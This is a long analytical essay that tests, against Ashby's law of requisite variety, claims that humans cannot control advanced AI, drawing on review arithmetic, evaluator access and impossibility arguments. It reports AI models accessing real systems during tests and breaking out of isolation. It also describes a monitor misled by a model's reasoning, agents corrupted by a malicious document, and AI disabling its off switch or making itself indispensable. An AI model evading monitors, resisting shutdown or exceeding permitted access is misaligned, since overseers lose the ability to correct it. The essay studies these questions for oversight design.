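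This argument starts from a sound definition of requisite variety, and its assumptions about the AI are generous enough that its conclusion doesn't depend on deception. The weak step is the assumption that a bigger system must ask more questions that need different answers. The rate of questions might stay constant if the system can apply old answers to new cases. Someone who has told a human assistant a hundred times which invitations to decline doesn't usually have to answer a thousand such questions the following year. People might also be able to explain what they want in a finite number of answers, after which the questions would stop.

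A system that keeps entering unfamiliar situations might ask people more questions every year. Researchers could measure this by giving a system more work and counting how many of its questions per hour need a new answer. Ashby's law doesn't predict that this number will grow, but it implies that people will fall behind if the number exceeds their capacity and no default answer is acceptable.

*The Queen's Dilemma*, a post by the mathematician Daniel Murfet on the forum LessWrong, gives a different reason to worry about slow humans. In its example, an AI plays White in a game of chess, and a human and another AI share Black. The human may move only the queen, and only after rolling a six. The AI partner makes all the other moves. If the human tells it to put winning first, it may learn to position the pieces so that the human's queen can't do much damage.

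In the law's terms, a human who can move the queen or pass has up to 28 choices on an open board (27 moves and the pass), or 4.8 bits, about once every six turns. If the AI partner leaves the queen only one legal move, the human has two choices, or 1 bit. The human still plays as often but has much less influence over the game. Counting how often a person can intervene can therefore overstate that person's control.

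Murfet appeals to Ashby's law only briefly in the post, writing that it "suggests fundamental limits to human control over more capable systems". A reader asked how, and guessed that a more capable system has more moves available than a human does, so the law applies with the AI as the source of disturbances and the human as the regulator. The reader also asked how Murfet would express capability in terms of variety.

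Murfet's reply was narrower than the original sentence. Murfet cited Ashby's result about channel capacity and described a world full of advanced AIs whose actions are the disturbances. Ashby had observed that a species survives by keeping disturbances away from its genes. Murfet suggested that people have something comparable to protect in their minds, and that protecting it requires a correcting channel of some minimum capacity. Murfet presented this as part of a wider, still exploratory set of ideas in which people and machines regulate each other.

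The reply doesn't define capability in terms of variety, but the narrower claim doesn't require that definition. Simple programs sending thousands of different scams an hour could overload people's ability to respond, while a highly capable system that acts once a week might not. To apply the law to Murfet's case, someone would have to specify what people need to protect and which AI actions threaten it. Until then, the argument is an analogy, though it uses the right part of the theorem.

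Another commenter attributed the dilemma to the instruction to put winning first. The human wants to play as well as win, so a partner pursuing the human's goals would accept winning less often to give the human some control. In Ashby's terms, that control is a second essential variable, which the instruction left out.

### Sixty reviews an hour

Suppose a company's AI agent attempts 10,000 actions an hour, and one employee can judge 60 of them. The other 9,940 get a default response. Blocking them would stop almost all of the agent's work, while allowing them would mean relying on their being harmless.

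Now suppose that 50 of the 10,000 actions are payments, the rest are opening files and sorting messages, and only the payments can affect anything the company cares about. A simple program can pick out the payments, and the employee can review all 50 with time to spare. The agent could take a million actions an hour without adding to the employee's work, as long as the number of payments stayed at 50.

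An employee who can check every payment can't necessarily correct each one fully. Suppose each payment is too high by a whole number of euros from 0 to 15, giving 16 classes of error, and the employee has four responses: reclaim nothing, €4, €8 or €12. The no-repeat condition holds, as it did for the dial with twelve positions, so at least 16/4 = 4 possible outcomes must remain for each payment. At best, these are errors of €0, €1, €2 and €3. Four responses are therefore enough if the company can accept losing up to €3 per payment, but the employee needs all sixteen if every payment has to be exact.

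This arrangement depends on the filter that selects the 50 actions, and payments are unusually easy to select. Suppose the 50 were instead messages that might mislead a customer, mixed in with 9,950 actions that couldn't. If the filter missed one in ten of those messages, five an hour would go out without review, however good the employee was.

False alarms can do even more damage. In the following table, the filter catches all 50 misleading messages but also flags some harmless actions, and the employee can't tell which flags to check first.

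| Harmless actions flagged | Total flagged per hour | Misleading messages reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 60 | 50 |
| 1 per cent | about 150 | about 20 |
| 5 per cent | about 550 | about 5 |
| All (no filter) | 10,000 | 0.3 on average |

So a filter that correctly passes 99 per cent of harmless actions still leaves most misleading messages unreviewed. Even the random check in the bottom row has some value, because at 60 actions an hour it would find about twelve misleading messages in a 40-hour week. That is far too few to protect the customers who received the rest, but enough for the company to learn that the agent needs repair.

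The filter also has to work in time. If all 50 messages arrive at nine o'clock and the employee handles one a minute, the last waits until about 9:50. The delay does no harm if the agent holds the message until then, but the review is useless if the agent has already sent it. Telukunta and colleagues rightly require enough human capacity for the busiest moment, not just for the average. They also recommend a separate channel that sends the most serious alerts straight to an accountable executive.

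Some dangers appear only when actions are combined. A filter that checked Janssen's two agents one action at a time would allow both reading the document and sending the message, because each is permitted. To detect the danger, it would need to track information passing from one agent to the other.

The agents also should not be able to influence what reaches the reviewer. Telukunta and colleagues want reviewers to receive a short account of what an agent intended, how far it departed from that and what remedy the system proposes. Reviewers can read these summaries faster than raw records, but Telukunta and colleagues also describe a hypothetical attack in which a malicious document corrupts several agents and the resulting summaries make the manipulation look acceptable. Reviewers therefore need some way to check whether a summary is true.

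They also propose adjusting an agent's freedom to its record. If a company tolerates one bad decision in 1,000 and its agent makes 80,000 decisions a day, the agent has a daily "error budget" of 80. As it uses up this budget, more of its decisions go to people for review. This is sensible for an agent that makes few decisions, but the employee in the example above has time for only ten more reviews an hour. Unless the agent also slows down, the queue for review will be longest on the days it makes the most mistakes.

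The arithmetic shows that reviewers can become a bottleneck, but there is little evidence on how often overloaded reviewers cause real failures. In a collection of 62 documented failures of AI agents, Telukunta and colleagues classified only two as primarily failures of human oversight, in which a person was in place to intervene but lacked the capacity, understanding or authority to do so. One of those two involved a conventional computer intrusion. The count may understate the problem, because they assigned each failure to the earliest point at which a working safeguard would have stopped it and recorded later points as secondary causes. But secondary causes are hard to identify. When AI models from two providers classified the same failures, their lists of these causes overlapped by only 17 per cent on average.

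### Evaluators with employee-like access

If audits fall short because they happen only once, an obvious remedy is for the auditor to stay. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has tried both arrangements. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI with a fixed four-week window. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, as the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

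According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six members, and Anthropic supplied them with equipment and workspace. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their conclusions, but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

| | Fixed window, February to March | Employee-like access, from October |
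|---|---|---|
| When METR can look | During four weeks | For as long as the access lasts |
| What METR can see | Material the companies provide, including their most capable internal models | Anthropic's internal tools and systems |
| What METR can do | Publish, subject to redactions | Publish, subject to redactions |
| Who decides what happens to a model | The company | Anthropic |

The new arrangement mostly improves sensing. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), about a similar arrangement with a consulting firm, explains that embedded evaluators can watch models develop during training, follow the decisions about them and talk directly to employees. An evaluator who sees a safety test go wrong in March doesn't have to depend on a June report including it.

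METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) gives some idea of what deeper access can reveal. METR had a private version of the company's August report and extensive other non-public data. It agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates research. Deeper access made the audit better informed, but the public learned of this finding only when METR published it on 5 November, nearly four months after the date of those models.

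METR's power to respond changed much less. It can report incidents and check whether Anthropic keeps its commitments, but Anthropic says it remains responsible for the safety of its own models. If METR found a dangerous model, its main response would be to publish. As with the public inspection agents discussed earlier, someone else would then have to judge the evidence and act. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but outsiders had limited means to check those conclusions.

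Before the October announcement, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR couldn't effectively oversee the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges objected that METR has too few staff, close social ties to people at AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. Anthropic's lack of a veto over publication partly answers the last objection, but METR still needs Anthropic's permission to be there, while a government supervisor doesn't need the bank's.

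Whether six people are too few depends on what they have to regulate. At 60 judgments an hour each, they could review 360 agent actions an hour, far too few for a large fleet. But if they only check a few dozen important decisions a year, such as whether to release a model or weaken a safeguard, six may be enough. Their work is therefore limited evidence about the audit claim, because evaluators who watch how a company makes decisions don't replace a system that responds to each dangerous action as it happens. A company with many agents probably needs both.

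Giving auditors more access won't help if nobody knows how to interpret what they find. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that discussion of auditing is ahead of the science, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. A model may do well on an alignment test because it is safe, or because training taught it to do well on such tests. METR reports a similar difficulty at Anthropic, where much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and left researchers at both organizations uncertain. A test on which safe models scored differently from models merely trained to do well on tests would resolve this, but having more evaluators read the same ambiguous results would not.

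## Does the law rule out human control of superintelligent AI?

Some writers argue that nobody could control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every kind of thinking, under any arrangement. In their view, a company could not solve the problem by hiring more reviewers, keeping better records or giving its auditors more access. Two of these writers cite Ashby's law as part of the proof.

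### Knobs, dials and a fern

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, calls on governments to stop companies from building AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, partly because it would lead to superintelligence. Aguirre asks readers to imagine a chief executive whose staff all work a hundred times faster than their boss. A superintelligence would be even harder to direct, Aguirre argues, because the people in charge also couldn't follow its thinking.

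Aguirre then puts this gap "on a formal level" with Ashby's law. Roughly stated, the law requires a control system to have as many "knobs and dials" as the controlled system has degrees of freedom. Aguirre compares a person in charge of a superintelligence to a fern in charge of General Motors. Even if the bylaws required the company to do what the fern wanted, the two would differ so much in speed and range of action that the arrangement wouldn't count as control. Aguirre also wonders how long such a bylaw would last.

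Degrees of freedom are the independent ways a system can change, and many of them may not matter to its controller. Aguirre states the rule for any control system, so the cabinet of 1,000 relays is a counterexample here too, even though a superintelligence would be much harder to regulate. One three-speed fan keeps the cabinet's temperature acceptable. The number of knobs also doesn't measure variety, since one dial with a thousand positions has as many settings as three dials with ten positions each.

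The comparison with the fern combines differences in the number of options, speed and understanding, but Ashby's law is only about the number of options. Suppose the fern can only be green or brown, which gives it one bit. One bit can still have large effects. British coal miners used to take canaries underground because carbon monoxide affected the birds first, and the miners left if a canary fell off its perch. This worked because leaving was the right response wherever the gas came from, and because the miners wanted to live. Similarly, if General Motors stopped its production lines whenever the fern turned brown, one bit would be enough to halt production. It wouldn't be enough to choose among a hundred car designs, because that would take a hundred distinguishable instructions.

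Speed is another problem. In a later paper, *Control Inversion* (2025), Aguirre imagines a chief executive who experiences time at a fiftieth of the company's rate, so one eight-hour day for the executive is ten working weeks for everyone else. The executive makes fewer decisions for each one the staff make, which the law covers. But much of the trouble comes from delay, which Ashby's game leaves out because R always replies before the outcome occurs. If the staff had to wait for the executive's signature before building a factory, they would build very slowly, but the executive would still control which factories they built.

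Some opponents of limits on AI's intelligence want to use waiting this way. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) recommends restricting what AI systems control, especially critical infrastructure, and argues that compulsory authorization delays slow superintelligent agents disproportionately. Suppose a permit takes 30 days and a human team needs 100 days to plan a project. The team can apply on the first day and lose no time. An AI that plans the project in one day still has to wait for the permit, so it finishes about three times as fast as the team instead of a hundred times as fast. The paper concedes that its measures can't stop an agent that bypasses the checkpoint before anyone reacts and can immediately use whatever it has taken over.

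Understanding is a separate issue from speed and options. A patient who knows nothing about surgery can stop an operation by refusing it, but can't judge whether it is the right one. Aguirre fears that people will end up in this position with AI, accepting one good piece of advice after another until their role is to click "yes, go ahead". Giving them more options wouldn't help, because they would have no basis for choosing among them. The information form of the law describes this well, since a choice unrelated to the danger can't reduce it. Whether people will know so little depends on the AI and on the tools they have for inspecting it.

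Aguirre uses a longer story about the fern to consider whether people could control a superintelligence through intermediaries. A first-grader, won over by the fern's pleasant fronds, writes instructions for a second-grader, who writes some for a third-grader, and so on up to the chief executive of General Motors. Aguirre expects the company to do what the fern wants only to the extent that the people at the top happen to care about children and ferns. Ashby's mains stabilizer is an intermediary that works, but unlike the chief executive, it has no aims of its own. Control through intermediaries therefore depends on whether engineers can build powerful ones that reliably do as people ask, and comparing the fern's options with the company's doesn't settle that.

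Aguirre writes that the impossibility of control "approaches a mathematical fact". A note explains that he wrote "approaches" because the formal results are less thorough and less well checked than those of pure mathematics, and because some carefully constructed AI might have provable safety properties. *Control Inversion* also allows that formally verified systems, developed with extreme care and expanded gradually, might lead to a superintelligence that people control. If Ashby's law ruled out control, extreme care would make no difference. The rule about knobs and dials is an analogy, because it keeps the idea of matching options but drops the law's conditions. Using it to formalize differences in speed and depth of thought is a conflation.

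### Five properties of control

*Control Inversion* defines "meaningful human control" by five properties: comprehensibility, goal modification, behavioural boundaries, decision override and emergency shutdown. Ashby's law can limit each of them under some conditions:

| Property | People need many distinct responses if | A few may be enough if |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensibility | they have to act differently on each thing the AI might be doing | they only need to know whether a certain danger is present |
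| Goal modification | they want to pick one exact goal out of very many | they want to switch to one of a few standard goals |
| Behavioural boundaries | each forbidden act needs its own barrier | one barrier stops them all |
| Decision override | they have to replace each bad decision with the right one | cancelling the decision is always acceptable |
| Emergency shutdown | different situations need different procedures | one procedure stops the AI safely every time |

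Understanding an AI is different from regulating it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) treats comprehension, instruction and control as three separate human abilities, and defines control as the ability to keep or regain control of a situation, especially when people can't understand or instruct the AI in the normal way. By that definition, people may still control an AI they don't understand, whereas by Aguirre's they have already lost part of their control. The difference is partly about words, but it matters for Ashby's law, because people can respond correctly without understanding everything, as long as they can tell apart the situations that need different responses.

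For goal modification, the law limits how precisely people can specify a goal, because a message of b bits can pick out at most 2ᵇ different goals. This is rarely much of a restriction. A short paragraph carries perhaps 300 bits, enough to single out one goal from more possibilities than there are atoms in the observable universe. Aguirre's main worry about goals is that an advanced AI could understand the goal it is given and ignore it, just as some psychopaths know what other people consider right and don't care. He thinks nobody has a method, even in theory, for making such an AI care.

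A boundary can be easy or very hard to enforce, depending on what has to cross it. If an AI runs on a computer with no connection to a power station, none of the commands it might compose can reach the station. But if the AI's job is to advise the station's engineers, somebody has to separate good advice from bad, and the advice may take millions of forms.

The law restricts human control most when people have to override an AI's decisions. Suppose an AI flies an aircraft, and whenever it makes a mistake, a pilot has a second to choose the only correct manoeuvre out of 32. The pilot needs 32 responses and has to process 5 bits of information in that second. Cancelling the AI's decision isn't enough, because someone still has to fly the aircraft. But if the AI only proposes changes to next year's timetable, the airline can reject a bad proposal and keep the old timetable.

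Ashby's law doesn't rule out an emergency shutdown that works, however intelligent the AI is, because shutdown is the same response to anything the AI does. People still have to know when to use it, unless they are willing to shut down every such system or not build one at all, which is close to what Aguirre recommends.

### Would the switch still work?

Aguirre would probably reply that a superintelligence would interfere with its off switch. A note in *Keep the Future Human* grants that the risk from an AI pursuing its own aims could be fairly minor if people could still shut it down. It then lists ways an AI might prevent this, including deceiving people, copying itself to other computers and accumulating power. The first argument of *Control Inversion* is that control is adversarial and would pit people against something faster and more strategic than they are. Import AI, a newsletter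 about AI research, commented that the paper "gestures at some of the hardest parts of AI safety".

This is a claim about the outcome table. It adds a third row to the usual choice between leaving an AI running and shutting it down:

| Situation | Leave running | Order a shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is harmless | work done | work lost |
| The AI is dangerous and the switch works | harm | no harm |
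| The AI is dangerous and has disabled the switch | harm | harm |

In the bottom row, neither response prevents harm. One response that the AI couldn't disable would be enough to prevent it, but adding any number that it could disable wouldn't help. If this row is realistic, Aguirre's conclusion could be right even though Ashby's law doesn't establish it. Showing that the row is realistic would require evidence that an AI would have a reason to disable the switch and would be able to.

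*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to make people less likely to stop it, because they might do so before it finishes. The AI needn't hate people or fear death. The paper acknowledges that this is an older idea of Steve Omohundro's and Nick Bostrom's under a new name. It also limits the argument to cases where the AI regards its goal as settled, the goal does not depend on the survival and welfare of the people who hold the veto, and the AI believes that being stopped could never correct a mistake. An AI that thought it might have misunderstood its instructions would have some reason to keep its off switch working.

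An AI whose goals include human welfare has no reason to kill people, but it might still make them less likely to use their veto, because it can do this without hurting anyone. In the extreme case, people would still have a veto but could never use it effectively.

*Human Control* (2023) shows how this could happen even with an AI that always obeys. It calls people *vigilant* if they request a shutdown whenever one is needed, and an AI *obedient* if it shuts down on request. An obedient AI can avoid a shutdown request by making itself indispensable. Suppose an AI runs a country's hospitals, and its mistakes kill 10 patients a month. If nobody else can run the hospitals any more, shutting it down would kill 500, so a vigilant health minister would leave it on. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the same problem in organizations that keep the authority to shut a system down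 but have no acceptable way to continue essential services without it.

In Ashby's terms, working hospitals are a second essential variable, and the shutdown is no longer an acceptable response. The country could make it acceptable again by keeping enough trained staff to run the hospitals by hand. If a shutdown then killed 2 people instead of 500, the minister could order one as soon as the AI's mistakes became apparent. The staff would be expensive, and governments would be tempted to dismiss them after a few good years.

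More hopefully, a superintelligence might be able to disable the switch but choose not to. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) calls this property corrigibility and finds it paradoxical, since the AI would be accepting constraints it could overcome. Saying that the AI would value those constraints only restates the problem of how to give it the right values. The paper suggests that a capable AI might decide for itself to accept correction because it needs people's trust. But it also notes that emergency powers, from the Roman dictators onwards, have tended to expand and become normal when the conditions that kept them in check weakened.

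### A barrier that wasn't there

Some evidence about barriers comes from tests of current models. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises built by the same outside partner. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the company and its partner.

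The designers thought they had a uniform barrier. Without an internet connection, any attack a model tried would have been practice, and nobody would have needed to watch for attacks on real companies. The barrier was missing, so the table they relied on was wrong. The mistake was also hard to find. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but did not find a fourth, from January, until August. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

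The incidents are weaker evidence that AI will defeat a working barrier. Anthropic believes they wouldn't have happened if the exercises had been properly isolated, and it found no attempt to evade oversight or conceal evidence. It did find that the models behaved recklessly and tended to explain away signs that their surroundings were real. One model stopped its attack when it realized its surroundings were real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the exercise from earlier points.

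A separate case is closer to what Aguirre fears, because the models involved got past an existing barrier. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

Barriers against a dangerous AI may also depend on monitors, which can fail too. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught three of the incidents. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Another type, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the most serious incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as a simulation. Anthropic concludes that secure infrastructure can only be one of several layers of defence.

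### Yampolskiy's argument

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gives a more elaborate argument from variety in *On Controllability of AI*. It takes up only a few sentences in a survey of impossibility results from thirteen fields, one of which is astronomy. Yampolskiy asks how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence, and concludes that it can't do so completely. The steps that use Ashby's law are roughly these:

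| Step | Regulator | Source of disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The real world presents a superintelligence with almost infinitely many possibilities | Superintelligence | The world |
| 2. To be safe, it needs enough variety to meet them, so it has to be a general creator of knowledge | Superintelligence | The world |
| 3. To control it, people would have to limit what it can produce | People | Superintelligence |
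| 4. Limiting what it produces would take away the variety it needs | Both | Both |
| 5. People therefore can't control it | People | Superintelligence |

In steps 1 and 2 the superintelligence is the regulator, protecting people from the world, but in step 3 people need protection from it. The same agent can play both roles. For example, a guard dog protects a house from burglars, but its owner also has to stop it from biting the postman.

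The weak point is step 4, which assumes that the superintelligence needs the outputs people would forbid. A muzzled dog can't bite but can still bark, and if barking is enough to drive off burglars, the house is as safe as before. If only a bite will drive them off, the owner has to choose between protecting the house and protecting the postman. The law doesn't determine which case applies, because that depends on what it takes to drive off the burglars.

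"Almost infinitely many" doesn't support step 4 either. A ban on every English sentence containing the word "poison" would leave infinitely many sentences, but it might remove the one a doctor needed. However many outputs remain, they must include an acceptable response to every danger.

Part of the argument does follow from the law. If a superintelligence has to protect people from a million dangers that each need a different response, and people restrict it to a thousand responses, it will fail against at least 999,000 of the dangers. The restriction makes it a weaker protector, but it doesn't follow that people can't impose the restriction, which is the claim in step 5. They might prefer a weaker protector, or give the superintelligence a narrower job, such as designing batteries, and handle the dangers as they do now. Yampolskiy accepts something similar elsewhere in the paper, where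 he writes that people could give up some capability in return for some control and get a very beneficial system with only limited risk.

Yampolskiy could reply that nobody can write a rule separating useful outputs from harmful ones when a superintelligence keeps producing things no person has thought of. A new molecule might be a medicine or a poison, and perhaps only the superintelligence could tell which. This problem is serious, but it is about telling outputs apart. To assess it, researchers would need to measure how often people and their tools can distinguish a harmful invention from a useful one before anyone uses it.

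He also relies on the good regulator theorem, arguing that Ashby showed successful control requires a model and that people can't model a superintelligence. But the theorem, as he quotes it from Conant and Ashby, covers only the simplest of the best regulators, whose "model" can be very crude. As a commenter on the LessWrong post *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* points out, a thermostat controls a room's temperature without any information about how much heat the heater delivers.

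The survey also uses a definition from control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and other changing systems. A system is *controllable* if a control signal can move it through its entire range of configurations. A train isn't controllable in this sense if its range includes every place in the countryside, because no signal can make it cross a field, but its driver can still stop it at a red light. Similarly, people who want to avoid disaster need to be able to keep a superintelligence out of disastrous states, but they don't need to be able to put it into every possible state.

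### Regulators that learn from their errors

One of Yampolskiy's longest quotations comes from Ashby's 1958 paper and concerns *error-controlled* regulators, which detect a disturbance only through the error it causes. A regulator of this kind that prevented every error would have no information to act on, so Ashby calls it "fundamentally incapable of being 100 percent efficient". In a survey about superintelligence, the quotation seems to count against hopes of correcting AI as problems appear.

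A thermostat can't be 100 per cent efficient either. Suppose a draught would cool a water bath by 10 degrees if nothing responded, and the heater adds 9 degrees of warmth for each degree by which the bath is too cold. The bath settles one degree below its target, where the heater makes up the other nine. In general, if the draught would cool the bath by d degrees and the heater adds g degrees for each degree of error, the remaining error e is

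e = d/(1 + g)

With g at 99, the error falls to a tenth of a degree. It never reaches zero, because the heater would then switch off. Some controllers also add up past errors and can return the bath exactly to its target, but only after it has cooled. In practice, g can only be so large, because a heater that responds too strongly and too late makes the temperature swing up and down.

*Application of Cybernetics and Control Theory for a New Paradigm in Cybersecurity* (2013) lists air conditioning and cruise control as other error-controlled systems. People trust cruise control with their lives, although it can respond to a hill only after the car has slowed down slightly. So the quotation shows that this kind of control is imperfect, not that it fails.

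The argument has more force where the first error could be fatal. Yampolskiy writes that, for potential existential impacts, "there is no such thing as partial safety". A regulator in that position, like a bomb disposal expert, can't wait for an error and then correct it, as a thermostat does when a bath cools. It has to act on signs that come before the error, as Ashby's imaginary perfect regulator does when it sees someone approaching the bath with a cold flask and turns up the heat in advance.

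So the main question is whether dangerous AI gives warnings that people can survive. The 2026 test incidents were such warnings. They harmed real organizations, but the damage was limited, and Anthropic responded by adding monitors, tests and rules for its partners. A superintelligence that could predict how people would react to small errors might avoid making any until it was ready to make a large one. We can't infer how likely that is from the incidents or from Ashby's law.

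Ashby was more optimistic about the law than Yampolskiy's use of it suggests. In another passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Ashby says he doesn't mean his emphasis on limits to be depressing. He compares the law to the conservation of energy, which at first seemed only to restrict what engineers could do but later proved extremely useful to them. He hopes his own limit will lead scientists to new strategies for complex systems.

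### Impossibility without variety

Later arguments for the same conclusion rely less on Ashby. Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, a journal version of the 2020 paper, still concludes that people can't "fully" control advanced AI. Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, defines complete control as full predictability together with total adherence to safety requirements. She argues that this is impossible because of incompleteness, indeterminacy, unverifiability, incomputability and incorrigibility, and doesn't include variety among her reasons. Such strict definitions make impossibility easier to prove but less alarming, because people already live with things they can't fully predict, such as dogs and the weather.

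The best-known of these arguments comes from the theory of computation. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) argues that no program could work out, for every possible program, whether running it would harm people. Yampolskiy uses a related result, Rice's theorem, by which no general test can decide whether a program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. These results don't depend on how many responses a regulator has.

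The usual answer is that engineers don't have to judge arbitrary programs, because they can build one whose safety they can prove. Yampolskiy agrees that this is possible in theory but doubts that it will happen. He estimates that 1 per cent of AI researchers work on safety, because a leading AI conference may attract 10,000 people and its safety workshop about 100. Even if safety researchers are ten times as productive as the others, he estimates only about a 9 per cent chance that the first general AI will be designed to be safe. But conference attendance is a poor guide to who will build such a system, and someone who cares about safety may still fail to prove that a design is safe.

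People can also control a program without predicting what it will do. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, but a timer that cuts the power after an hour will stop any program running on an ordinary computer. The timer is a uniform response, and it works on programs that nobody understands. It won't help if the program does its damage in the first minute or copies itself to another computer before the hour is up.

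## When variety is taken to mean power or intelligence

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) starts from what people want to go on doing, such as eating, having somewhere to live and enjoying each other's company, whereas most arguments that people will lose control of AI start from what AI might be able to do. The paper makes Ashby's requisite variety one of four conditions for being in control, but stretches it to cover heating power, the length of a hose and human skill, none of which is variety in the theorem's sense.

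### Control as setting and achieving goals

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set goals one can plausibly attain and then achieve them reliably. Goals that would be met anyway don't count, so nobody controls the sunrise. Buying a lottery ticket doesn't give someone control over the result, because winning isn't reliable. Power over one's surroundings isn't enough either, because a farmer who has a great harvest but can't cook will still go hungry.

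Their four conditions are roughly these:

1. Whoever is in control can set goals, and can change them when they fail.
2. There is a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening.
3. There is requisite variety, which they gloss as enough capacity to counteract disturbances.
4. The goals of the parts, such as a company's employees and machines, agree well enough with the goals of the whole.

Chin and colleagues ask whether people can still achieve their goals, not whether they have as many options as the AI. This avoids a mistake in Aguirre's rule about knobs and dials, which requires a controller to match whatever it controls. A shepherd with a dog can move a flock without deciding where each sheep steps. In Ashby's terms, the flock's position is an essential variable and each sheep's path isn't. Similarly, a hospital that wants its patients to get the right drugs on time doesn't need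 to track everything its scheduling software computes.

People can therefore also lose control without any AI gaining it. Chin and colleagues cite reports that in December 2025 an AI coding agent deleted and rebuilt part of Amazon's cloud service, causing an outage of more than 13 hours. Customers who relied on the service couldn't do what they had planned, although the agent hadn't taken over anything.

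The rule about foregone conclusions has an odd effect on passive protection. Suppose a house is so well insulated that it stays warm all winter without heating. Once it is built, its warmth is a foregone conclusion, so by this definition the occupants don't control their home's temperature, but a neighbour who keeps adjusting an old boiler does. The definition can still cover the insulated house, because the builders were in control when they chose the insulation. But someone who looks only for a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening could overlook the insulation, which protects passively, like the shell of Ashby's tortoise.

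### A heater in a blizzard

Chin and colleagues write that "the magnitude of the action itself must be sufficient", and that Ashby's law describes exactly this. Their main example is a heating system that has to keep an office within two degrees of 20°C. They conclude that the system lacks requisite variety if it can't produce enough heat during a blizzard.

Comparing two heaters shows what is wrong with taking variety to mean power or intelligence. Suppose the office needs 0.1 kilowatts of heat for each degree it is warmer than the outside air, and the outside temperature ranges from 10°C to −20°C.

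| | Weak heater | Strong heater |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | 100, from 0 to 2 kW | 2, off and 5 kW |
| Variety of a single choice | 6.6 bits | 1 bit |
| Office when it is 10°C outside | about 20°C | about 20°C, with the heater on 20 per cent of the time |
| Office when it is −20°C outside | 0°C at full power | about 20°C, with the heater on 80 per cent of the time |

The strong heater works by switching on and off, provided the office warms and cools slowly enough. Because it can switch repeatedly, its variety over an hour is more than 1 bit. But if both heaters can change setting equally often, the weak one has more possible sequences over any period, and it still leaves the office at freezing point. Adding a thousand settings between 0 and 2 kW wouldn't help, because 2 kW is too little power.

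A heater can also fail because it has too few settings. Suppose a caretaker chooses one setting each morning, the heater runs steadily at it, and the outside temperature stays constant during the day. Each setting then keeps the office between 18°C and 22°C over only a four-degree range of outside temperatures. The full range of outside temperatures is 30 degrees wide, so the caretaker needs at least eight settings (30/4, rounded up). With seven, the office would be too hot or too cold on some days, however powerful the heater. This follows from the form of Ashby's law that allows one response to handle several disturbances.

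Chin and colleagues are right that the weak heater will fail in the blizzard, but they conflate a shortage of heat with a shortage of variety. The heater does lack a response, namely the 4 kW setting it would need, so in the blizzard row of Ashby's table none of the 100 columns gives an acceptable outcome. However, the law concerns how many different responses a regulator has, and the problem here is which ones it has. If an engineer replaced one of the 100 settings with a 4 kW setting, the heater could keep the office warm in the blizzard with no more settings than before.

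They remark that insufficient variety means a lack of "something", which can take many forms. But if every shortfall counts as a lack of variety, the diagnosis no longer helps anyone choose a remedy. If an office's heating is 2 kW short, a manager who knows this would buy a stronger heater or insulate the walls, but one who is told only that the heating lacks variety might buy a heater with finer controls. The broader meaning also loses the law's main practical use. The caretaker can prove before buying anything that seven settings are too few, but no similar calculation turns kilowatts into a number of settings.

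### Hoses, patrols and elections

Chin and colleagues give many other examples of insufficient variety, and these differ in how close they are to Ashby's law:

| Example | What is missing | Would more kinds of response help? |
|---|---|---|
| A firefighter's hose doesn't reach from the hydrant to the fire | Length | No, unless one of them reaches further |
| A political party can't afford the advertising its opponents buy | Money | Only if one of them is cheaper |
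| A guard sees an entrance once every three minutes | Information | No, because the guard doesn't know when to use them |
| A company receives 1,000 information requests at once, with a legal deadline | Time to answer them | Only if one answer can deal with many requests |
| A warehouse has enough space for a delivery, but its shelves don't fit the boxes | Usable arrangements of the shelves | Yes, if one of them fits the boxes |

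The information form of the law does cover the guard's problem. It also covers a thermostat that measures the temperature only once a year, which Chin and colleagues say lacks "temporal" variety. Suppose each day's weather falls into one of eight equally likely bands, each needing a different setting, and is independent of the day before. The year's weather then contains 365 × 3 = 1,095 bits, and a single reading supplies 3 of them. The heater will be wrong on most days, however powerful it is and however many settings it has. Real weather is easier to handle, because cold days tend to follow cold days and the date alone helps predict the temperature.

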